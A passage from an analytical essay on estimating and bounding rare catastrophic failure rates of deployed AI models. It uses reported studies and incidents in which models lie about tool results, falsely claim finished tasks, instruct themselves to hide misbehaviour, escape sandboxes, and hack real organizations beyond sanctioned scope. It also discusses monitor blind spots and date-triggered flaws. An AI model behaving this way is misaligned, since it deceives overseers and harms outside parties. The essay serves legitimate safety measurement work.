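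For very rare failures, this method takes too much data. If a failure occurs once in 100 million interactions and the monitor misses half, an auditor has to read about 200 million unflagged interactions to find one on average. Only language models could read that many. If the second layer has the same blind spots as the first, it will find nothing however large the sample is.

Social media companies face a milder version of the problem when they estimate how much prohibited content users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples risky and widely viewed items more often than others. To keep the estimate unbiased, such a system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 items.

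Auditing high-risk traffic more heavily makes the estimated failure rate more precise when the sample contains failures, but it can make the upper bound worse when the sample contains none. A million random audits without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million. If 900,000 of those audits go to the riskiest 1% of traffic, only 100,000 are left for the other 99%, where the bound rises to 3 in 100,000. A developer can get a lower bound only by assuming that the risk scores accurately predict where failures occur.

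### Late harm and missing traffic

Some harm appears months after the conversation that caused it, so the latest part of a record is always incomplete. If every harm took exactly six months to surface, a one-year record would cover only the conversations from its first half, and the upper bound would double. Delays usually vary, and if they follow an exponential distribution with an average of one year, only 37% of the harm from a year of steady traffic will have surfaced by the end of that year. The bound is then 8.2/*N* instead of 3/*N*, even if someone traces every harm that has surfaced back to its conversation.

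OpenAI's fourth layer can find some harm that a conversation doesn't show, because it has access to records of what an agent did on the company's computers. But when a chatbot user causes harm after the conversation, the developer has to rely on victims, police or journalists to discover it and connect it to the chatbot.

Other interactions never reach the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said the company monitors its most advanced models across most internal and external settings, including all internal settings where the models use tools. Diario TI reports that external monitoring leaves out one of the two interfaces through which software calls the models. For external traffic, OpenAI also doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers, so it may never confirm whether they were failures. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that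 reviewed an earlier version of the internal monitoring system, found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

Losing a random 10% of the traffic raises the upper bound by only 11%. But if the missing traffic differs from the rest, the bound applies only to the traffic the monitor read. All the failures could be in the missing 10%, and the record would look the same. This is especially concerning when users decide what a developer may analyze, because someone planning a crime has a reason to opt out.

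### The hypothetical assistant with imperfect monitoring

Suppose the monitor reads a random 10% of the assistant's 10 billion conversations and flags half of the catastrophes in them. The upper bound on the catastrophe rate rises twenty-fold, from 3 in 10 billion to 6 in a billion. At that rate, the assistant would cause an average of 60 catastrophes a year, of which the monitor would read six and flag three.

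At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor wrongly flags 100,000 of the billion conversations it scans. Checking these flags at five minutes each takes about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people.

The bound is higher still if the sensitivity is uncertain. If the 50% estimate comes from the monitor catching 10 of 20 planted cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 27%, at 97.5% confidence. Using 97.5% confidence for the failure count too keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more, and the bound becomes 3.7/(1 billion × 0.27), or about 14 in a billion.

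Sixty mass-casualty events a year would make the news even if the monitor missed them all, but someone would also have to trace them to the assistant to lower the bound. If investigators could do this 80% of the time, independently of the monitor, the two together would catch 81% of catastrophes, and the bound would fall from 6 in a billion to 0.37 in a billion. A developer has no obvious way to measure how often investigators would succeed, so the bound in this example stays at 6 in a billion.

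## The failure rates measured in real use so far

OpenAI has measured how often its models misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, the rates range from about 1 in 310 replies for the most common behavior to 1 in 45,000 for the rarest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from the company's sample of 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

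The study's main purpose was to forecast failure rates before a model's release. The researchers picked user messages at random from recent conversations, cut each conversation off after that message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions for each behavior) labeled the replies, and the share it labeled as failures was the forecast. After the release, the same grader labeled replies from real traffic, and the researchers compared the two rates. The forecast can therefore match the later rate even if the grader misses many failures.

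The grader checks for 20 behaviors. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. The table gives some of the results as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
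| Claiming to have finished a task it did not finish | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Support for extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The lowest GPT-5.4 rate, 2.2 in 100,000, corresponds to about 15 replies in a sample of 700,000. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.5 in 100,000.

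### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers made 60 forecasts, one for each behavior in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the forecast and measured rates was 0.91. Some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even a method that gets only their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

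Williams and colleagues had predicted in a public registration that the simulation would beat this assumption. It didn't. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The score for each behavior was

−[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of failures in *N* real replies. A lower score is better. Common behaviors dominate the average. The simulation's poor forecast for untrue facts counted against it about 70 times as much as its better forecast for extremism counted in its favor, so the test says little about rare failures.

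The simulation was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this to choose a method, since they don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

OpenAI's usual alternative to the simulation is a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers checked how often each method correctly predicted whether the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content would rise or fall. Among the 13 changes by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, and the researchers counted ties as errors. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10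 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

Failure rates on challenging prompts are also hard to convert into rates in real use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the relevant prompts and GPT-5.4 on 5.7%, yet their rates in real use were almost equal, at 38 and 39 per 100,000 replies. On prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0%, but it helped with such crimes in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies. By contrast, OpenAI found that models that often reason about how people oversee them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

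The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 in 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2 in 100,000, or 21 times as high. To test whether out-of-date conversations were the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained. They came from differences between the simulation and the live service, probably because the simulation generated replies with different software. OpenAI has since fixed this. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

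### New kinds of misbehavior

A grader with fixed instructions finds only the behaviors those instructions cover. To look for other behaviors, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of the conversations. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior at a rate of about 0.003% or higher.

They chose this threshold by assuming that the audit would catch any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new behaviors, and divided the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is the rate at which a behavior has only this chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

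Pr[Binomial(*N*, θ) < 10] = 0.05/10

The solution is an expected count of 20, which in 700,000 replies is a rate of 2.86 in 100,000, or 1 in 35,000. If a perfect grader already looked for the behavior and found none in the sample, the upper bound would be 3/*N*, or about 0.43 in 100,000. Not knowing what to look for makes the bound almost seven times as high.

The audit found no new behavior in GPT-5.4, so the prediction held if both assumptions are correct. The evidence for the first assumption is limited. Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but calculator hacking was fairly common. If the audit needed 50 examples to recognize a new behavior instead of ten, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 10,000. A behavior just below the original threshold could still occur almost 29,000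 times a day on a service that sends a billion replies a day.

### Changes over time and missing traffic

A single rate per model hides a lot of variation. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it. For the behaviors whose rates varied most, the change of model made more difference than the week. This affects whether developers can pool data from several versions. The weekly variation comes from both users and OpenAI, which changed the models' standing instructions during the deployments. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

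The measured rates also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample contains only conversations with the Thinking models, which reason before they answer. It excludes users who withhold their data, temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, requests from other companies' software, and work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In most of the excluded coding traffic, the model can edit files and run programs, and a model that behaves well in a chat may behave differently when it can do those things.

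In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous, so a second model made up the results of its tool calls. At first, another model shown a real and a simulated version of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, which raised the rate to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Failure rates in the simulated tasks were similar to those in the real coding traffic.

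If a behavior never appears in 120,000 tasks, the lowest upper bound on its rate is 1 in 40,000 tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same method to forecast misbehavior in internal Codex traffic for its newer flagship model.

People outside OpenAI can make similar but less accurate forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. They are useful for roughly checking a developer's claims, although the researchers tested them only against ChatGPT.

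### Why incident counts are not rates

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic, such as trying to bypass a monitor. Her unnamed sources said the number could grow well beyond that. The count alone doesn't measure how dangerous the models are, because nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many interactions produced the incidents. For example, 30,000 incidents would be a rate of 10% in 300,000 test runs, but one in a million in 30 billion conversations.

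The total also combines incidents from real use with incidents from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. It includes both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and most of the incidents caused no known harm. Mills' sources said the companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low failure rate can produce a very large count.

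A failure rate measured in test runs may be very different from the rate in real use. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic had designed these runs so that the model couldn't solve the task without escaping. The result shows what the model may do in that situation, but ordinary users rarely create it.

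A failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked into three organizations during tests, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. In September, the company reported a fourth incident after scanning about 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower. The rate fell because Anthropic had searched far more material and counted transcripts instead of test runs, not because the models had become safer. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so its July count had been too low.

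The number of public reports also depends on what companies choose to disclose. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published its disclosure rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Under the framework, any employee can refer a case for investigation and ask the company to publish it. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behavior and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has solved the problem.

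ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI warns against using the reports to estimate frequency, because they are an initial selection and don't cover all known cases. An earlier dispute shows that the count also depends on what OpenAI considers an incident. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 but didn't disclose this because it didn't consider the hijacking a security incident. If OpenAI starts reporting such cases, its count will rise even if its models' behavior doesn't change.

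Two of the six reports show the difference between a count and a rate. Both concern the summaries that an agent writes for itself so that it can continue a long task. In the first, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI calls this extremely rare, but the count alone isn't enough to calculate a rate. In the second, GPT-5.6 Sol told itself in its summaries to hide mistakes or misbehavior. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during that model's training and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. The detected rate fell to about an eighth, although both figures come from training rather than real use.

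Readers can calculate a failure rate from an incident count when the developer also publishes how many interactions it searched, what unit it counted and what qualified as an incident. OpenAI has no industry standard to follow and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies, researchers and regulators.

### How far these rates are from catastrophe

The next table compares the measurements, again per 100,000 units. The smallest detectable rate for a known behavior is 3/*N*, from the rule of three. A rarer behavior can still appear by chance, as extremism did in the GPT-5.2 sample. The last two rows come from Anthropic's reviews, not from ordinary use.

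| Measurement | Unit | Sample | Rate per 100,000 | Smallest detectable rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known behaviors, GPT-5.4 | Reply | 700,000 | 2.2 to 322 | 0.43 |
| New behaviors, GPT-5.4 | Reply | 700,000 | None found | 2.9 |
| Known behaviors, GPT-5.2 | Reply | 200,000 | 0.9 to 268 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's July review | Test run | 141,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's September review | Transcript | 481 million | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |

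The ChatGPT samples are far too small to measure how often catastrophic failures happen. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one case would be about 10%.

For the hypothetical assistant, imperfect monitoring raised the upper bound to 6 catastrophes in a billion conversations. That is about 3,700 times lower than the rarest rate measured for GPT-5.4, and the gap is wider if each conversation contains several replies. If the assistant's true rate were at this bound, a random sample of 700,000 conversations would have a 0.4% chance of containing a catastrophe. At that rate, a sample would need about 1.7 billion conversations to contain ten catastrophes on average.

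The measured rates of less serious failures can't be used to estimate the rate of catastrophic ones without further assumptions. GPT-5.4 helped with violent crime in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, which is about 111 replies in the sample. A reply gets this label if the model complied with the request, regardless of how much damage the reply could do. If one such reply in a million led to deaths on a mass scale, a service with a billion replies a day would cause a catastrophe about every six days. If the share were one in a trillion, it would cause one every 17,000 years or so. A sample with 111 of these replies is too small to distinguish between these two shares.

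## When situations that allow a catastrophe are rare

An opportunity is an interaction in which an AI system could cause a given harm if it acted badly. A million conversations about homework contain almost no evidence about how the system would respond to someone who wanted to release a pathogen, because they don't give it that opportunity.

The failure rate *p* depends on how often opportunities arise and on what the system does with them. Let *q* be the opportunity share, the fraction of interactions that are opportunities, and let *r* be the failure rate per opportunity. An interaction that isn't an opportunity can't contain the failure, so

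*p* = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* × *r*

If *N* interactions have gone by without a failure, the rule of three gives *q* × *r* ≤ 3/*N*, and dividing by *q* gives

*r* ≤ 3/(*N* × *q*)

*N* × *q* is the expected number of opportunities in the record. The bound on *r* comes from applying the rule of three to these opportunities alone. The table shows the exact bound after 10 billion conversations without a failure, assuming perfect monitoring.

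| Opportunity share (*q*) | Opportunities in 10 billion conversations | 95% upper bound on *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 95% |

Suppose two assistants have each handled 10 billion conversations without a catastrophe. One would always refuse to help with a mass-casualty attack, while the other would always help, but nobody able to carry out such an attack has asked it. The logs are therefore not enough to tell which assistant is dangerous. The upper bound of 3 in 10 billion on the catastrophe rate *p* is valid for both. For the dangerous assistant, though, *r* is 1 and *p* equals *q*, so the bound is a limit on how often its users give it an opportunity.

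Even if opportunities arise, there may be too few to expose the dangerous assistant. With an opportunity share of 1 in 10 billion, it has a 37% chance of a clean record. The difference between the two assistants has little practical effect as long as people keep using them the same way, because catastrophes are very unlikely with either. It becomes important once people start using them for something else.

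### Counting opportunities

To calculate a bound on *r*, a developer has to know how many opportunities the record contains, and it can miscount them without noticing. When Anthropic's models hacked three real organizations during tests, the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. Anyone who had counted the opportunities to attack a real organization beforehand would have counted zero.

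Anthropic's July review missed the fourth incident because it overlooked some transcripts in which the model had internet access. The later search of 481 million transcripts began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged (Anthropic, 2026). Even the 9.2 million is not a count of opportunities, because a web address can appear in a transcript when the model has no internet connection.

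Chatbot logs omit many of the facts that make a conversation an opportunity. A request for help with a pathogen could lead to mass deaths only if the user has a laboratory, some skill and the intention to use the answer. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 such requests, all of which the model refused, but only ten came from people who could have acted on an answer. The upper bound on *r* is 0.3% if all 1,000 count as opportunities, but 26% if only the ten do.

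The 1,000 refusals are evidence about *r* only to the extent that serious requests resemble idle ones. There is a good argument for counting all 1,000, because the model can't observe who has a laboratory and should respond in the same way to a dangerous user and a curious one who write the same thing. But dangerous users may write something different, since they have more reason to split the request into harmless-looking parts, invent a cover story and keep trying after a refusal.

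Whether a situation is an opportunity also depends on what the model can do. An open internet connection gives a model an opportunity to break into a company only if the model can hack, so an unchanged test can present new opportunities to a more capable model.

Even with a clear definition, estimating a small *q* takes a lot of data. If *q* is 1 in 10 million, a set of 1.3 million random conversations, the size of OpenAI's sample, has an 88% chance of containing no opportunity. A sample of 100 million would contain about ten. With a count of ten, the 95% interval for *q* runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. A cautious analyst has to use the low end, which doubles the upper bound on *r*.

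Finally, *r* is an average over different kinds of opportunity. Anthropic replayed parts of the test in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, and changed what the model saw. With the original text, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays. When researchers added a banner to the system's output saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the rate was zero. A bound on *r* from past data therefore applies to future opportunities only if they contain a similar mix of warnings, permissions and temptations.

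### Rates measured when the opportunity is present

Failure rates can be high when every run gives a model an opportunity to cause harm. *Incident Report* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

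| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate is 8% of runs, with 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models took no such actions, but the 95% upper bound on their average rate is 6.6%, so this doesn't show that they are much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are also less certain than the number of runs suggests, because AISI found that the 19 actions belonged to a few connected lines of behavior.

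The 8% is an estimate of *r* for one narrow kind of opportunity, a difficult hacking task with open internet access and no filters. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules. The counts show that harmful behavior is not extremely rare in such conditions, at least for Mythos 5, but how often it happens in ordinary use also depends on *q*. If 1 in 10 million agent tasks created the same conditions, the failure rate would be about 1 in 120 million tasks, compared with about 1 in 120,000 if 1 in 10,000 did.

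AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is consistent with a low *q*, but also with a low *r* in commercial products, which have the filters that AISI switched off. None of the 19 actions was a catastrophe, and AISI has found no real-world harm from them. Calculating a rate for catastrophes would therefore require another factor to account for how often such actions succeed and how much damage they do.

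Anthropic's results show a larger gap between *p* and *r*. Anthropic searched 481 million internal transcripts, most of which gave the model no such opportunity, and found four incidents. It then simulated hacking tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

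Multiplying these percentages by a guess at *q* would not give a reliable forecast. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to make the models misbehave, which probably raised the rates. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment. The rates also depend on the scenario. In a simplified reconstruction of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models tested, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack.

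### When exposure grows

A bound on *p* holds only while *q* stays roughly the same. Suppose a coding assistant suggests commands, and a person decides whether to run them. One in 10 million of its interactions gives it an opportunity to do serious damage, and it takes 1 in 100 of these. Its failure rate is therefore one in a billion, and it has a 37% chance of completing a billion interactions without a failure. If it does, the developer would calculate an upper bound of 3 in a billion.

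Encouraged by this record, the developer lets the assistant run commands itself, and *q* rises to 1 in 10,000. The assistant still misuses 1 in 100 opportunities, but its failure rate is now one in a million, more than 300 times the old bound. The bound on *r* still holds. The old record contained about 100 opportunities, so *r* is at most 3%. Multiplying this by the new opportunity share gives a bound of 3 in a million on *p*, which is also correct. The developer needs to know both opportunity shares to do this calculation, and the result is valid only if the new opportunities resemble the old ones.

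Exposure can grow without any change to the software. Users may give an agent access to their email, let it work overnight instead of for ten minutes, or start using it in a hospital or a power company. People often make these changes because they trust a system that hasn't failed. But its safety record comes from the earlier, more limited use, so it is poor evidence that the new use is safe.

A judgement about exposure can become outdated. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it considered the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models. AISI says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

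Developers and testers can also reduce *q*. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and was able to resume most of its evaluations. If the next thousand runs contain no attack on an outsider, this may be because the agents can no longer reach one. That result would be evidence of a lower *p*, but little evidence that the models themselves had become safer.

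### Reweighting an old record

If a developer knows how use will change, it can give more weight to the old logs that resemble future use. Suppose it has a million logs without a failure, and only 100 of them come from agents working on live systems. It expects such agents to account for half of next year's use. Each log's weight is its type's expected share of future use divided by that type's share of the old logs. Each agent log therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000, and every other log gets a weight of about 0.5.

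The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how many equally weighted observations would give an average of the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The weights add up to a million, so the numerator is 10¹². In the denominator, the 100 agent logs contribute 100 × 5,000², or 2.5 billion, and the other 999,900 logs together contribute only about 250,000. The effective sample size is therefore about 400, which means that the million logs of mostly harmless use provide about as much information as 400 logs drawn at random from next year's traffic.

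With 400 logs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.75% on next year's failure rate, but even this is too low. Kish's formula assumes that the outcome is equally variable in both types of log, but all the failures could come from agents on live systems. The 100 agent logs contain no failures, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% in that kind of work. That work will make up half of next year's use, so the overall rate could be 1.5%, the bound that 200 logs would give.

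Small changes in use reduce the effective sample size much less. If agent work made up 10% of the record and will make up 20% of next year's use, the million logs have an effective sample size of 900,000. If the record contains no agent work, reweighting can't make up for the gap. An analyst won't notice the gap from Kish's formula, because the formula sums only over logs in the record.

### Constructing the situation

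Researchers can create opportunities in tests instead of waiting for them to occur. A hundred constructed opportunities without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on *r*. When one interaction in 10 million is an opportunity, it takes a billion real interactions to collect as many. Creating opportunities is the best solution to the problem of their rarity, and testing a single dangerous question takes only a prompt and someone to judge the answer.

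Measuring how often an agent would cause a catastrophe is harder when doing so would take many steps, such as obtaining money, renting servers and copying itself to them. A current agent may almost never complete the whole sequence, so testers would need a huge number of runs. Phuong and colleagues introduced a shortcut in 2024. They divided a task into milestones, set up the start of each one as if the agent had completed the earlier steps, and ran the agent ten times from there. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all 40 runs.

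*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses such a result to calculate how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of completing the whole task could exceed 1%. Each attempt is a try at one milestone. With 97.5% confidence, the 40 failed runs support a limit of 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

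Both limits start from the highest success rates that the tests leave plausible. If the agent succeeds at each milestone with probability *x*, it fails all 40 runs with probability (1 − *x*)⁴⁰. Setting this probability to 2.5% gives an *x* of about 8.8%.

If every failure resets progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of *x*⁴, or about 0.006%. In *B* attempts, the run of four can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, or any later one, so there are *B* − 3 possible positions. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

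(*B* − 3) × *x*⁴

This stays below 1% up to *B* = 169. A computer-assisted calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes anywhere among its *B* attempts. With *x* at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and more than 1% in eleven. After 169 attempts it is over 99.9%. The same 40 failed runs are compatible with a risk below 1% or with near-certain completion, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

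The number of tests a developer needs differs even more. The table's last column is for a stricter target, a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts.

| What the agent loses when it fails | Attempts covered by 40 failed runs | Failed runs needed to cover a million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All progress | 169 | About 1,200 |
| Only that attempt | 10 | About 16 million |

Real agents often keep their progress. When Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package during one of Anthropic's tests, it needed an email address, and its first approach required a phone number. It couldn't get a number for free, and then couldn't get the money to pay for one. According to Anthropic, the model went back, found an email provider that its target accepted, and published the package. This also violates the calculation's assumption that an agent can't go around a milestone by a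 different route.

The calculation also assumes, and the milestone tests can't check, that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from a prepared situation as from those it reaches itself in deployment, whatever has happened before. The calculated limits on risk are too low if the prepared situations are harder than the real ones, and merely cautious if they are easier. Prepared situations could be harder because an agent may know tools it built in earlier steps better than ones a researcher left for it, and because it may learn from its failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite 2024 work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the full task.

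The limits would also be wrong if one cause affected all the steps at once. Suppose that in 8.8% of its tasks an agent becomes convinced that nothing around it is real and then succeeds at every step, while in all other tasks it fails at every step. Its success rate in tests of single milestones would be 8.8%, as in the calculation above, but it would complete the full task 8.8% of the time instead of 0.006%. Mythos 5's belief that its surroundings were fake could be such a cause.

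Researchers can construct only the situations they think of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests.

### The hypothetical assistant's opportunities

Suppose one in 10 million of the assistant's 10 billion conversations is an opportunity for a catastrophe, for a total of about 1,000 opportunities. The monitor read a random 10% of the conversations, so it read about 100 opportunities, and it would have flagged half of any catastrophes among them. The upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity is 3/(100 × 0.5), or 6%. An assistant that helped with one in every 20 feasible plans for mass murder could plausibly have produced this record.

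The developer could lower the bound by searching for opportunities instead of reading conversations at random. If a filter could find all 1,000 opportunities and the monitor read them with the same sensitivity, the bound would fall to 0.6%. Using the same monitor on 1,000 constructed opportunities would give the same bound, provided that they resembled the real ones. If the developer had overestimated how common opportunities are, and only one conversation in 100 million was an opportunity, the monitor would have read about ten opportunities and the bound would be 52%.

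Suppose the developer then connects the assistant to laboratory equipment, and the opportunity share rises tenfold, to one in a million. If the failure rate per opportunity is unchanged, the bound on the catastrophe rate rises from 6 in a billion conversations to 6 in 100 million. At that rate, the expected number of catastrophes in a second year with the same traffic would be 600 instead of 60.

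## When interactions are not independent of one another

The 6% bound on the hypothetical assistant's failure rate per opportunity is calculated as if its 100 opportunities were independent tests. Two interactions are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If the 100 opportunities came from 20 groups of people, and each group tried the same thing five times, the assistant may have passed closer to 20 independent tests.

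Interactions often share a cause. A model that has accepted a false cover story early in a conversation will probably still accept it in its next reply. One user's sessions reflect the same habits and aims. A company that puts the same template in front of every customer's message repeats any weakness in that template thousands of times. A jailbreak posted on a forum can spread to thousands of users in a day, and agents that share a memory or exchange messages can pass on a bad idea without human involvement.

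The most general common cause is that every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers a developer sets during training that determine how the model behaves. A trick that reliably fools one copy will therefore fool all the others, whereas different bank clerks may not all fall for the same trick.

The rule of three can still hold when every conversation uses the same weights. The failure rate *p* describes one model, and if users bring it unrelated problems, the outcomes can be as independent as throws of a single die. They stop being independent when many copies meet the same trigger. Suppose a model has a flaw that takes effect only after a certain date. Ten billion conversations before that date could all go well, and every copy could then fail on the same day.

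### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a similar problem, because people in the same village or household resemble each other. They measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups, or clusters. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses exam grades as an example. All students in a seminar group have the same grade if ρ is 1, and their grades are independent of one another if ρ is 0.

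For a rare failure, ρ is approximately the probability that one interaction in a cluster fails, given that another did. If one of a user's conversations contains a failure and, on average, half of that user's other conversations do too, ρ is about 0.5.

The effect on the sample size follows from the variance of the number of failures in a cluster. Let *v* be the variance of a single outcome and *m* the number of interactions in the cluster. Each interaction contributes *v*, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρ*v*:

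*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With independent interactions, the variance would be *mv*. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing *N* by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

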